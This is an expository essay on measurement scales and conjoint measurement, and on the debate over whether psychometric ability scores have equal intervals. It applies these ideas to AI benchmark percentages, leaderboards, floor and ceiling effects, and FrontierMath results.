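# Ordinal and cardinal measurement of AI and human abilities

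## Order, intervals and ratios in measurement

An ordinal measurement ranks things from least to most. A cardinal measurement also gives the size of the gaps between them. Published tests of AI systems and people include both kinds of figures, such as ranks, percentages, ratings and hours of work. These figures look alike on a chart, so readers can easily mistake the gap between two of them for a measured amount when the test established only their order.

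Suppose a developer releases models A, B and C a year apart, each better than the last. To say that B is better than A, we only need to know their order. To say that progress sped up, we have to compare two differences and show that the improvement from B to C was larger than the improvement from A to B, which we cannot tell from the order alone. To say that C is twice as capable as A, we have to compare their abilities as a ratio, which makes sense only if there is some point at which ability is zero.

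A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is an item, and the usual score is the percentage of items that a system gets right. Ability is a number estimated for a test-taker, and difficulty is a number estimated for an item. Together they predict the chance that the test-taker succeeds on the item. A fixed reference task is one that testers give unchanged to every test-taker, human or machine, so that they can compare the results.

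### Comparative and quantitative concepts

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel distinguished concepts that compare from concepts that measure. In *On Explication*, the opening chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap (1950) divided scientific concepts into classificatory, comparative and quantitative ones. Torfehnezhad's *What is Logical about the Logical Interpretation of Probability?* illustrates the three kinds with weight. "Heavy" sorts things into a class, "heavier" compares two things, and "the weight of this thing is 7 kg" assigns a number.

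Comparative concepts can also come with numbers, which can cause confusion. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, runs from 1 to 10. According to the University of Auckland's *Hardness*, Friedrich Mohs chose ten minerals and arranged them so that each scratches the one below it but not the one above. Corundum is 9 and diamond is 10. The test shows only whether one mineral scratches another, so the numbers record only the minerals' order. Mohs could have kept the numbers 1 to 9 for the other minerals and given diamond 500, and every prediction about which mineral scratches which would have stayed the same.

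Differences in mass, by contrast, can be checked with a balance. A 3 kg weight and a 4 kg weight in one pan balance a 7 kg weight in the other, which shows that the third weight exceeds the first by 4 kg. Relabelling the 7 kg weight as 500 kg without changing the other labels would make the arithmetic false.

The steps of the Mohs scale are unequal: the difference in hardness between 8 and 9 is greater than that between 2 and 3, according to teaching material from the Mineralogical Society of America (2022). Scratching shows only which of two minerals is harder, so comparing the steps requires a second method, such as pressing a hard point into the mineral under a known load. Similarly, the ranks on a leaderboard, a public table that orders AI models by their results, do not show whether first place is far ahead of second.

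### Stevens's four scale types

The standard vocabulary for measurement scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which responded to a dispute over whether human sensation could be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science had appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and after seven years its 19 members still disagreed. S. S. Stevens, a psychologist whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, argued that they were really disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and then asked what kind of scale a given set of rules produces.

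His answer depends on which transformations a scale permits. A transformation systematically replaces every number on a scale with another, and it is permitted if the new numbers keep all the information in the old ones. Scales that hold more information permit fewer transformations. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, matched AI examples to Stevens's types, and the last column below is based on those examples.

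| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permitted transformations | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football players' numbers | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any that preserves order | Mineral hardness | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Comparable differences as well | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit | A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model |
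| Ratio | A true zero as well | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Mass, length | Training time, energy use |

Temperature is an example from the interval row. The formula °F = 9/5 × °C + 32 changes both the size of the degree and the position of zero. It converts 10, 20 and 30 °C to 50, 68 and 86 °F. The steps are still equal, which is a fact about temperature, but their size changes from 10 to 18 because the size of a degree is a convention. On a ratio scale the zero is fixed, so we can convert units only by multiplying, as when we multiply inches by 2.54 to get centimetres. Time appears in both rows. Dates are on an interval scale because people chose where each calendar starts, but periods of time are on a ratio scale, so one period can be exactly twice as long as another.

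When the type of a scale is in doubt, Stevens proposed asking how its numbers could be changed and still serve their purpose. If one could add a constant, the scale is not a ratio scale. If one could square or cube the values, it is not an interval scale either. If one could swap any two values, the numbers do not represent an order.

Stevens later distinguished ratio scales that have a natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives counts of separate objects and probabilities as examples, and calls such scales "absolute" because they permit no transformation.

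Perrier is right to use the word "hypothetical" in the interval row, because fitting a statistical model does not by itself make the intervals real. The ordinal row also needs justification. Perrier points out that one system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, in which case there may be no single order of capability across all tasks. A claim that B is better than A must then specify the task or rely on a defensible rule for weighing one task against another.

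### Which claims survive a change of scale

A claim is meaningful, in the technical sense, only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted transformation of the numbers. A claim that is true on one version of the scale and false on an equally good version depends on how the numbers were assigned.

*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the textbook case of one place at 20 °C and another at 10 °C. We can't conclude that the first is twice as hot, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the places are at 68 and 50 degrees. The claim that the first place is hotter holds in both scales, and so does the claim that the two places differ by as much as 30 °C differs from 20 °C.

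The problem with averaging ordinal numbers is harder to notice. Larroulet Philippi compares two groups of minerals, one with Mohs numbers 2, 3 and 4 and the other with 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. Replacing each number x with 2 to the power x preserves the order, but the first group becomes 4, 8 and 16, which average about 9.3, while the second becomes 8, 8 and 8. Taking square roots of the original numbers also preserves the order, but gives the second group the higher average, about 1.73 against 1.72. Scratch tests give no reason to prefer any of these numberings, so they can't determine which group is harder on average.

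Some comparisons of averages still hold under every order-preserving transformation. Group A always has the higher average if, at every level of hardness, the share of A at or below that level is no larger than the share of B, and at some levels it is smaller. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. For example, the group 3, 4, 5 dominates the group 2, 3, 4. The condition is demanding, but Larroulet Philippi notes that no weaker one guarantees the result when the measurements give only order.

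The psychologist Joel Michell argued, and Larroulet Philippi agrees, that the issue is whether an inference is valid, rather than whether a statement is "meaningful". The phrase "twice as hot" is intelligible, but it doesn't follow from one Celsius reading being double another. The test works the same way whichever term is used.

### A worked example with three scores

Suppose that models A, B and C, released a year apart, score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same benchmark. One way to state the gains is in percentage points. Another is in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that number:

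log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For model B, p is 0.80, the odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

| Model | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0 | | |
| B | 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 30 | 1.39 |
| C | 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 15 | 1.56 |

Progress slowed when measured in percentage points, with the second year's gain half the size of the first, but sped up when measured in log-odds, with the second gain about 12% larger. Both columns put the models in the same order, because log-odds rise whenever the percentage rises. If the benchmark score is only an ordinal measure of ability, the two columns are equally good, and neither the claim that progress sped up nor the claim that it slowed passes the test.

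The columns give different results because a percentage stops at 100, so a model already at 80 can gain at most 20 points, while log-odds grow without limit as failures become rare. The odds of success multiplied by 4 from A to B and by 4.75 from B to C. Someone who has to check every output for errors may care more about the fall in the failure rate, from 50% to 20% and then to 5%, while someone who pays for each solved problem may care about the percentage points.

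The percentages are still correct. On a benchmark of 100 items, model C solved exactly 15 more than model B, and that is an absolute count. But using the count as a measure of ability is a problem, because the difference depends on which items the benchmark contains. A benchmark with more hard items and fewer easy ones would have spaced the same three models differently.

All three models took the same fixed reference tasks, which makes their scores comparable, but the size of the gains still depends on the choice of column. Choosing between the columns requires some further fact that gives differences in ability a size. Whether such facts exist is a harder question than how to do the arithmetic.

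### Between ordinal and interval

Researchers have never fully followed Stevens's rules, and Stevens did not expect them to. He thought that most scales psychologists widely used were ordinal, and that strictly speaking nobody should compute means from them. Yet he allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and warned that such means are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. His 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, the latter with a question mark. A standard score is the number of standard deviations a raw score lies above or below the average. The question mark seems right, because subtracting an average and dividing by a constant cannot make unequal steps equal.

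Statisticians have attacked the typology more broadly. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that designers of statistical software were basing their programs on it without answering the criticisms it had met from the start or considering decades of progress in data analysis. Larroulet Philippi argues that the typology has too few categories. Many scales could lie between those that allow any order-preserving transformation and those that allow only x′ = ax + b, and what a researcher knows often supports one of these intermediate scales.

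Differences can be ordered without being measured in units. The mineralogists' remark about the Mohs scale is an example, since it ranks one gap above another without giving the size of either. If there were good evidence that the step from model B to model C was larger than the step from A to B, the values 0, 1 and 3 would fit it, and so would 0, 1 and 2.1. Progress speeds up in both cases, but the evidence doesn't settle by how much. The claim that "progress is speeding up" therefore requires only an order of the relevant differences, not a full interval scale. A ranking of the models alone doesn't provide that order.

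Knowing a limit on how unequal a scale's steps are also lets researchers compare some gaps between levels. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher who knows that no step on a scale is three or more times as large as any other. That researcher cannot treat the steps as equal, but can conclude that a gap of three levels anywhere on the scale is larger than a gap of one level anywhere else.

Larroulet Philippi's other example is a scale that permits only concave transformations, which keep the order and never stretch the upper part of the scale relative to the lower. Suppose this were known of the percentages 50, 80 and 95. A point near the top would then count for no more than a point lower down, so the second gain, with half as many points, would be at most half the first. "Progress slowed" would be true under every permitted transformation. The log-odds column would be ruled out, because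 above 50% log-odds do stretch the upper part. Knowing instead that points near the top count for more would rule out less. Both columns would still be possible, and the direction of the trend would depend on how much more those points count.

Researchers disagree about how well such intermediate scales fit into formal measurement theory. Larroulet Philippi concedes that results by the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens cast doubt on whether these scales can have theorems like those that underpin Stevens's types, and proposes describing the scales by what researchers believe about the intervals instead. Rizza (2025) counters that recent critiques, including Larroulet Philippi's, have separated measurement theory from the scientific work that motivated it.

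## When an attribute counts as a quantity

An interval scale is useful only if the attribute it measures has differences of a definite size. A balance can show that mass does. There is no comparable instrument for ability, so a claim about how much more able one test-taker is than another needs other evidence that differences in ability have a definite size.

### Joining objects end to end

In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions under which the levels of an attribute stand in numerical ratios. Length is the easiest case. We can measure a table by laying copies of a short rod end to end along it and counting the copies. Measurement theorists call this kind of joining concatenation.

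The count works as a measure because certain laws hold for rods. Joining two rods always makes a rod longer than either, and the order of joining doesn't affect the total length. Rods of equal length can replace each other without changing the total. If one rod is shorter than another, some further rod would exactly fill the gap. Enough copies of any rod, however short, will together exceed any given length.

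These laws are facts about rods, and they don't hold for everything. If we pour 50 ml of alcohol into 50 ml of water, we get less than 100 ml of liquid, so volumes don't add when we mix liquids, although masses do.

How much bigger one object is than another also depends on the operation we use to compare them. Cubes with edges of 1, 2 and 3 cm have the same order whether we compare their edges or their volumes. If we line up their edges, the steps between them are equal. If we fill them with water, they hold 1, 8 and 27 ml, and the second step is almost three times the first.

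The British physicist Norman Campbell based his theory of measurement on concatenation, the joining of objects. He called measurement fundamental if it rests on concatenation, and derived if it rests on laws that connect quantities we can already measure. Density is an example of derived measurement, because joining two blocks of iron does not make them denser, but we can divide their mass by their volume. Campbell sat on the British Association committee on the measurement of sensation, and he held that sensations did not count as quantities because nobody could add them together.

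Two 1-metre rods make 2 metres whatever we use them for, but the result of combining two test-takers' abilities depends on the task and on how far their errors overlap. Suppose that each solves a certain problem 10% of the time. If they work separately, fail independently and can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If both fail because they lack the same piece of knowledge, the chance stays at 10%. If they distract each other, it may fall. Running more copies of an AI system doesn't avoid this problem, since copies often share the same gaps.

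An attribute can be a quantity even without a concatenation operation. Temperature is a quantity, but mixing water at 40 °C with water at 20 °C does not produce water at 60 °C.

### Trading test-takers against tasks

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to establish intervals without joining objects together. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a related result in 1960. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors together determine the order of some outcome. Here the factors are the test-taker and the task, and the outcome is the success rate. The method uses only the order of the success rates, so it does not assume that the gap between 20% and 30% equals the gap between 60% and 70%.

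The aim is to find a number a for each test-taker and a number x for each task, where a higher x means an easier task, such that:

a(i) + x(j) > a(k) + x(l) exactly when test-taker i succeeds more often on task j than test-taker k does on task l.

Such numbers exist only if the success rates meet several conditions. The simplest is independence, or single cancellation. A test-taker who does better than another on one task must do better on every task, and the tasks must have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If a test includes both coding and translation, a model that does better than another at coding but worse at translation violates this condition.

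Independence gives an order of test-takers and an order of tasks. It does not determine what happens when a stronger test-taker faces a harder task and a weaker test-taker faces an easier one. Those comparisons contain the information about size, because they pit a difference in ability against a difference in difficulty. Double cancellation restricts how they can turn out:

- if a(2) + x(1) > a(1) + x(2)
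- and a(3) + x(2) > a(2) + x(3)
- then a(3) + x(1) > a(1) + x(3).

For numbers, this follows from adding the two upper lines and cancelling a(2) and x(2), which appear on both sides, but for success rates it is a prediction that could fail. Suppose test-taker 2's advantage over test-taker 1 is larger than the drop in ease from task 1 to task 2, and test-taker 3's advantage over test-taker 2 is larger than the drop from task 2 to task 3. Then the two advantages together should be larger than the two drops together, so test-taker 3 should do better on task 3, the hardest, than test-taker 1 does on task 1, the easiest.

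Solvability requires that the factors have enough levels to match each other. If someone solves the easier of two tasks 20% of the time, there must be someone else, actual or possible, who solves the harder one exactly 20% of the time. We can use such matches to construct a scale with equal steps. Suppose this second person solves the easier task 35% of the time. We then look for a third person who solves the harder task 35% of the time, and so on. Each new person exceeds the last in ability by the same amount, the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. This works like laying copies of a rod end to end, and the steps are equal even if they differ in percentage points.

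The Archimedean condition requires that enough of these equal steps, however small, will pass any test-taker in the group, so no difference is infinitely larger than another. Researchers cannot test solvability or the Archimedean condition directly with a finite set of results, but they can test them indirectly through longer cancellation conditions, beginning with triple cancellation in tables with four rows and four columns.

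When all these conditions hold, the numbers a and x exist and are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other additive solution has the form a′ = ka + c and x′ = kx + d, with the same positive k in both. Ability and difficulty are therefore each measured on an interval scale, and they share a unit.

Even then, the choice of scale is partly a convention. If we replace every number x with 2^x, sums become products and every prediction about order stays the same. Test-takers at 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2 and 4. The intervals between them are equal if we describe ability and ease as adding but unequal if we describe them as multiplying, much as the steps between the cubes depended on how we joined them.

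### A table with no additive scale

The success rates below show how the method can fail. Task X1 is the hardest and X3 the easiest.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .10 | .20 | .60 |
| A2 | .30 | .40 | .65 |
| A3 | .50 | .70 | .80 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so independence holds, and we can rank the test-takers and the tasks without conflict. A2 on X1 (.30) is higher than A1 on X2 (.20), and A3 on X2 (.70) is higher than A2 on X3 (.65). Double cancellation then requires A3 on X1 to be higher than A1 on X3, but A3 on X1 is .50 and A1 on X3 is .60, so double cancellation fails.

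No choice of numbers for the test-takers and tasks can reproduce this order by addition. Converting the success rates to log-odds, or applying any other increasing function to them, does not change this, because the argument used only their order.

If A3 solved X1 62% of the time instead of 50%, an additive scale would exist. One solution gives the test-takers 0, 2 and 5.5 and the tasks 0, 1 and 4. Another gives the test-takers 0, 3 and 7.5 and the tasks 0, 1 and 5. The gaps between successive test-takers are 2 and 3.5 in the first solution and 3 and 4.5 in the second. Nine cells are therefore too few to determine the exact ratio of the gaps, but they are enough to determine which is larger. A3 succeeds more often on X2 than A2 does on X3, so the gap between A2 and A3 is larger than the gap between X2 and X3. A1 succeeds more often on X3 than A2 does on X2, so the gap between X2 and X3 is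 larger than the gap between A1 and A2. Any additive scale for the changed table must then put A3 further above A2 than A2 is above A1. If the three were successive models released a year apart, we could say that progress sped up, but not by how much.

However, one such table is a weak test. Nine different success rates can be ordered in 42 ways that keep all the rows and columns in order, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation, so results with no additive structure could easily pass by luck. Larger tables are harder to pass by luck because every choice of three rows and three columns gives another test. A four by four table contains 16 of these tests, and a five by five table contains 100.

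### Michell's charge against psychometrics

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has produced numerical scales of ability for over a century. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since 1990 that psychometricians are not justified in calling these scales measurements. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he also applies the argument to item response theory, the family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty from answers to test items.

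Michell starts from the claim that psychometric theories need abilities to be quantities. An item response model typically makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. If levels of ability had only an order, there would be no such difference to put into the formula.

He adds that whether abilities are quantities is an empirical question, and that they may not be. An attribute can have only an order. For example, a course might go from counting to fractions to algebra, with each stage presupposing the one before. Students who reach a later stage have gone further, but the distance from counting to fractions need not have a definite ratio to the distance from fractions to algebra.

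Michell charges that psychometricians do not test the hypothesis that the traits they study are quantitative. He knew of no research programme devoted to it and no body of evidence in its favour. Textbooks on item response models usually state three assumptions: that answers depend on a single trait, that nothing else systematically links a person's answers, and that the success curve has a particular shape. They leave out the assumption that the trait is quantitative. When a model fits badly, researchers question one of the three stated assumptions and rarely consider that the trait may not be quantitative.

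Finally, Michell argues that psychometricians have hidden from themselves their failure to test whether the attributes they study are quantities. Stevens defined measurement as any assignment of numerals by rule. Under that definition, any test that produces numbers measures something, so the question of quantity never comes up. Michell also accuses psychometricians of reading Stevens's scale types backwards. They routinely applied linear transformations to test scores and concluded that the scores formed an interval scale, when the structure of the attribute should determine which transformations are permissible. He uses the term "pathological science" for a field whose researchers accept a hypothesis without testing it and do not notice that they have done so.

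Michell explains this by psychologists' need to make their field look like a quantitative science and, after the Second World War, to win research grants. He may be right, but his charge doesn't depend on that explanation, because researchers with good motives could leave the same hypothesis untested. His remedy is milder than his label suggests, since he would exempt anyone who openly treated quantity as a provisional assumption that someone still had to investigate.

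### Latent variables as hypotheses

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answered an earlier version of the charge and conceded much of it. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over an infinite series of imagined repetitions of the test, and no data could contradict that definition. They also agreed that psychologists too often add up item scores and call the total a measurement. But they denied that the charge applies to item response theory.

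The conditions of conjoint measurement are exact, but real answers are noisy because people guess, misread and lose concentration. To allow for chance, we have to use probabilities of success, which nobody observes directly. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued that item response models are what remains of conjoint measurement after this change, and that the Rasch model, in which all items have equally steep success curves, is a probabilistic version of it.

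They also replied that researchers do test whether a trait is quantitative, together with their other assumptions. A model that combines a quantitative trait with a particular curve makes predictions, and researchers regularly reject such models when the predictions fail. No science tests its hypotheses one at a time (the Quine–Duhem thesis), so if testing them together were pathological, all of science would be pathological.

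Borsboom and Mellenbergh's deepest disagreement with Michell is about what a measurement scale is. In axiomatic measurement theory, researchers observe relations such as "longer than" and construct numbers to represent them. In item response theory, researchers suppose that an unobserved attribute, called a latent variable, exists and causes people's answers, and then look for evidence of it. Michell believes that attributes exist independently of our tests, so Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued that he should not treat double cancellation as a requirement for measurement. A quantitative ability guarantees double cancellation only if ability and difficulty also combine by addition, and they might not. For example, a question might tempt the cleverest people into an overcomplicated answer, making it harder than another question for them but easier for everyone else.

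A small calculation supports them. In it, three test-takers have abilities of exactly 0, 1 and 2, and the log-odds of success rise with ability at a different rate on each task.

| Ability | Task 1: log-odds = ability − 2 | Task 2: log-odds = 1.2 × ability − 1.5 | Task 3: log-odds = 0.3 × ability + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .12 | .18 | .62 |
| 1 | .27 | .43 | .69 |
| 2 | .50 | .71 | .75 |

These success rates have the same order as those in the table that failed, and they violate double cancellation in the same place, even though the underlying abilities are equally spaced by construction. The violation occurs because success on task 3 depends only weakly on ability. A failed test therefore rules out an additive scale for those test-takers on those tasks, but it doesn't show that ability isn't a quantity.

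Michell answered that a good fit is weak evidence too. Test developers usually begin with a large pool of items and discard the ones that fit badly. He argued that with enough effort they could assemble items to fit any model, including Louis Guttman's, in which a person passes every item up to a certain difficulty and fails every item beyond it. Guttman's model requires only an order. If selecting items can produce a fit to either kind of model, a fit obtained that way can't show whether the attribute is a quantity or only has an order.

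Borsboom and Mellenbergh show that a failure of additivity is not necessarily evidence that an attribute isn't a quantity, and Michell shows that a model can fit well without giving evidence that the attribute is one. Researchers should still look for sharper tests, even if they accept the Quine–Duhem thesis. Double cancellation is in one respect a sharper test than the fit of a particular curve, because it doesn't assume a shape for the curve.

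### Measurement as modelling, and the case of temperature

Some philosophers think the debate puts too much weight on axioms. Eran Tal is a leading defender of model-based accounts of measurement. Perrier summarises measurement on this approach as coherently assigning a value to a parameter within a model of the measuring process. The approach distinguishes what an instrument indicates, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome that researchers infer from it, such as a level of capability.

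The official second is defined for an undisturbed caesium atom, but every real clock disturbs its atoms a little. Laboratories use physical theory to correct for the disturbances, and they trust the result because corrected clocks of different designs agree. By this standard, researchers could gradually justify treating the intervals on an ability scale as meaningful if different tests gave consistent values after independently justified corrections. But many experiments that don't involve clocks support the physics behind a clock correction, while a model of test-taking often has little support beyond the answers it was built to explain. Michell's question about the evidence therefore still applies.

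Temperature is the most hopeful precedent. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists came to measure temperature before they had a theory of what it was. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave the same readings at two fixed points but different readings in between. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, investigators seemed to need a thermometer they already trusted.

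Scientists escaped this circularity in stages. In the 18th century Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and checked which thermometer came closest to the expected result. Mercury did best, but the test assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. In the 1840s Victor Regnault assumed less and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Physicists used this theory to correct the gas thermometers that had helped them develop it.

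If those investigators had refused to treat degrees as intervals until they could prove it, they might never have proved it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants psychologists or AI researchers to stop using numbers until they have satisfied a set of axioms, but it gives less support to the numbers they use now. Thermometers with different fluids mostly needed modest corrections to agree, whereas different ways of scoring ability can give opposite answers about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, as percentages and log-odds did for the same three models. We also know only in hindsight that thermometry would lead to a successful theory.

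### Tests on human data

Researchers have checked whether human answers satisfy the cancellation conditions. They usually group people by total score and treat each group as a row and each item as a column, so each cell gives the share of the group that answered the item correctly. Perline, Wright and Wainer applied conjoint measurement to two such data sets in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979). Answers to a questionnaire about convicts on parole violated the conditions considerably, but intelligence test results from Danish troops did not.

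Real violations can be hard to tell from noise. Suppose each success rate in the failed table above came from 100 attempts. The argument depends on .70 being truly higher than .65, but the standard error of that difference would be about .07, which is larger than the difference itself. With 1,000 attempts per cell, the standard error would be about .02, and the difference would be reasonable evidence that the first rate is truly higher.

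The statistician George Karabatsos began developing Bayesian methods for this problem in 2001. Karabatsos (2004) proposed a general framework for testing exact axioms on noisy data without first rewriting them in probabilistic form, and tried it on 16 axioms, including double cancellation. For item responses, the approach estimates the chance of a correct answer in each cell while forcing the estimates into an order that the axioms permit. If the observed rates often lie too far from the estimates, the data probably violate the axioms.

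Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved the method and first tried it on simulated answers, where it could distinguish data that met the axioms from data that did not. On real answers, an existing test scale that had seemed to satisfy the axioms under Karabatsos's 2001 method failed under the improved one. In an article with the same title, Domingue (2014) evaluated the procedure in further simulations and applied it to a reading test designed to support equal intervals. A test designed for this purpose should have equal intervals if any ability scale does.

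Kyngdon's *Plausible Measurement Analogies to Some Psychometric Models of Test Performance* (2011), another study of reading items, supports the same conclusion. Kyngdon used a table with groups of readers as rows and items as columns. The conditions held only after he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the reading scale's difficulty values for the items.

A failure may matter little in practice. Domingue fitted the Rasch model to simulated answers that did not follow it and found that the resulting scale compressed the lower abilities. In further simulations, he used such scales to compare schools and evaluate educational interventions, and the distortions had only small effects on the conclusions. Those comparisons involve people of broadly similar ability. A scale that includes both weak and strong AI systems covers a wider range, and compression at the lower end could change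 the shape of a trend.

The number of test-takers also limits what the checks can find. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* compared simulated samples of 250 and 1,000 people. There is no obvious cutoff for an acceptable violation rate, so the study generated the distribution of rates expected when the axioms hold and compared the observed rates with it. The procedure often missed violations built into the simulated data with 250 people, but worked quite consistently with 1,000. Passing the check in a small sample is therefore poor evidence of equal intervals.

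### Applying the theory to AI

Perrier (2025) proposes applying this theory to AI evaluation, combining the axiomatic approach with probability theory, physical measurement standards and psychometric statistics. Perrier suggests declaring four things with every measurement claim: the objects and relations it concerns, the number system, the rule that maps those objects and relations to the number system, and the transformations that would leave the information unchanged.

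A leaderboard claim could easily meet this demand. The objects are the models, and the relation is "solves at least as many items on this benchmark". The mapping assigns each model its usual percentage score, and any order-preserving transformation is permissible. A claim that progress had sped up would need a narrower set of permissible transformations and a reason for narrowing it. Conjoint measurement could provide that reason, and Perrier mentions it as a way to build scales for AI attributes that involve a trade-off, such as performance against efficiency.

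The proposal is a research programme and doesn't test the axioms on AI results. The studies described above used answers from people or simulations, so they can't show whether any AI capability scale has equal intervals.

Some parts of such a test would be easier with AI systems. A person who has solved a problem remembers the answer, so psychometricians pool people with similar scores. Testers can give a model the same item 1,000 times, clearing its memory after each attempt, and estimate its success rate on that item. Independence may be a greater obstacle than noise. If the models rank differently on different tasks, as Perrier warned they might, the table violates independence, and there is no need to test double cancellation. Testers could restrict the table to tasks on which the models keep the same order, but then they would be selecting items to fit, which was Michell's complaint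 about human tests. It would be fairer to choose the tasks first, for reasons unrelated to fit, and then check the conditions on models that were not used to choose them.

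## What percent-correct scores and rankings establish

A model that solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks has solved twice as many as a model that solves 30. This ratio is valid without any theory of ability, because a count of solved tasks has a true zero. But most readers of a benchmark want to know how the models would do on other tasks, so they treat the score as evidence of an underlying ability. A model with twice the score does not necessarily have twice the ability. Federiakin (2025) argues in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that an average over items is only an ordinal measure of ability, because items differ in difficulty and the average treats them as interchangeable.

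### How the mix of tasks shapes a trend

Suppose tasks come in four levels of difficulty and each new model can solve tasks at one more level than the last. Model A solves the basic tasks, B also solves the intermediate ones, and C also solves the advanced ones. None of them solves an expert task. Two teams each build a benchmark of 100 tasks from these levels, with different numbers of intermediate and advanced tasks.

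| | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Second benchmark | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 90% |

Both rows show the same models, but the gain grows from 10 points to 40 on the first benchmark, so progress seems to accelerate, and shrinks from 40 points to 10 on the second, so progress seems to stall.

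Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't make the two benchmarks agree. The gains become 0.41 and 2.20 on the first benchmark, and 1.79 and 0.81 on the second. No order-preserving formula could place the three models identically on both benchmarks, because it would have to give model B's scores of 50% and 80% the same value. We also can't conclude that the models improved by equal steps. The levels are only ordered, so the step from intermediate to advanced may be larger than the step before it.

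Benchmark developers want tests on which current models score differently, so they have a reason to collect tasks that are slightly too hard for those models. A modest improvement can then let a model pass many tasks at once, which raises its score sharply.

Repetition has a similar effect when a leaderboard combines several benchmarks. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) ranked 354 model configurations using 148 benchmarks, some of which they listed several times without changing any score. The configurations moved by an average of 1.95 places when every listing counted equally, and by 0.63 places when similar benchmarks shared their weight. Both shifts are small in a field of 354, but the copies added no information and should not have changed the ranking at all.

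### Floors and ceilings

A score of 0% shows only that the model could solve none of the tasks, and a score of 100% shows only that it could solve all of them. Two models with perfect scores may therefore be equally able or differ greatly in ability. Researchers call this loss of information a floor effect at the bottom of the scale and a ceiling effect at the top. The loss begins before scores reach 0% or 100%, because a model at 95% has failed only a few tasks on which a better model could beat it.

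Lin and Lin illustrate both effects with two sets of competition mathematics problems. Some models score close to zero on AIME, while others score close to 100% on the easier MATH-500. A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can therefore still separate weaker ones that all score near zero on a harder test. Lin and Lin found some benefit in keeping such benchmarks. When they expanded their suite from ten curated benchmarks to all eligible ones, the rank correlation between their overall ranking of models and the rankings on held-out benchmarks rose from 0.804 to 0.839.

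On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows none of the answers will score about 25% by guessing at random. A score of 50% is twice as high, but that doesn't mean the model knows twice as much. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows about a third of the answers, since (50 − 25) / 75 ≈ 0.33.

Errors in the answer key can lower the highest attainable score, because a correct answer gets no credit if the key is wrong.

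### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows most of these difficulties. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3 form the main set, and Tier 4 is smaller and exceptionally difficult. A model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

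In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after correcting 135 of the original 350 problems and removing 12 more. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3, of which 285 are private, and 43 in Tier 4, of which 41 are private. Scores from before and after the change come from different tests, even though the name is the same.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4 in the new version of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The one-point difference is not meaningful, because a single Tier 4 problem is worth more than two points. But we would expect a clearly lower score on Tier 4 if the tiers ordered the problems by difficulty for this model, so problems that are harder for mathematicians may not be harder for a model.

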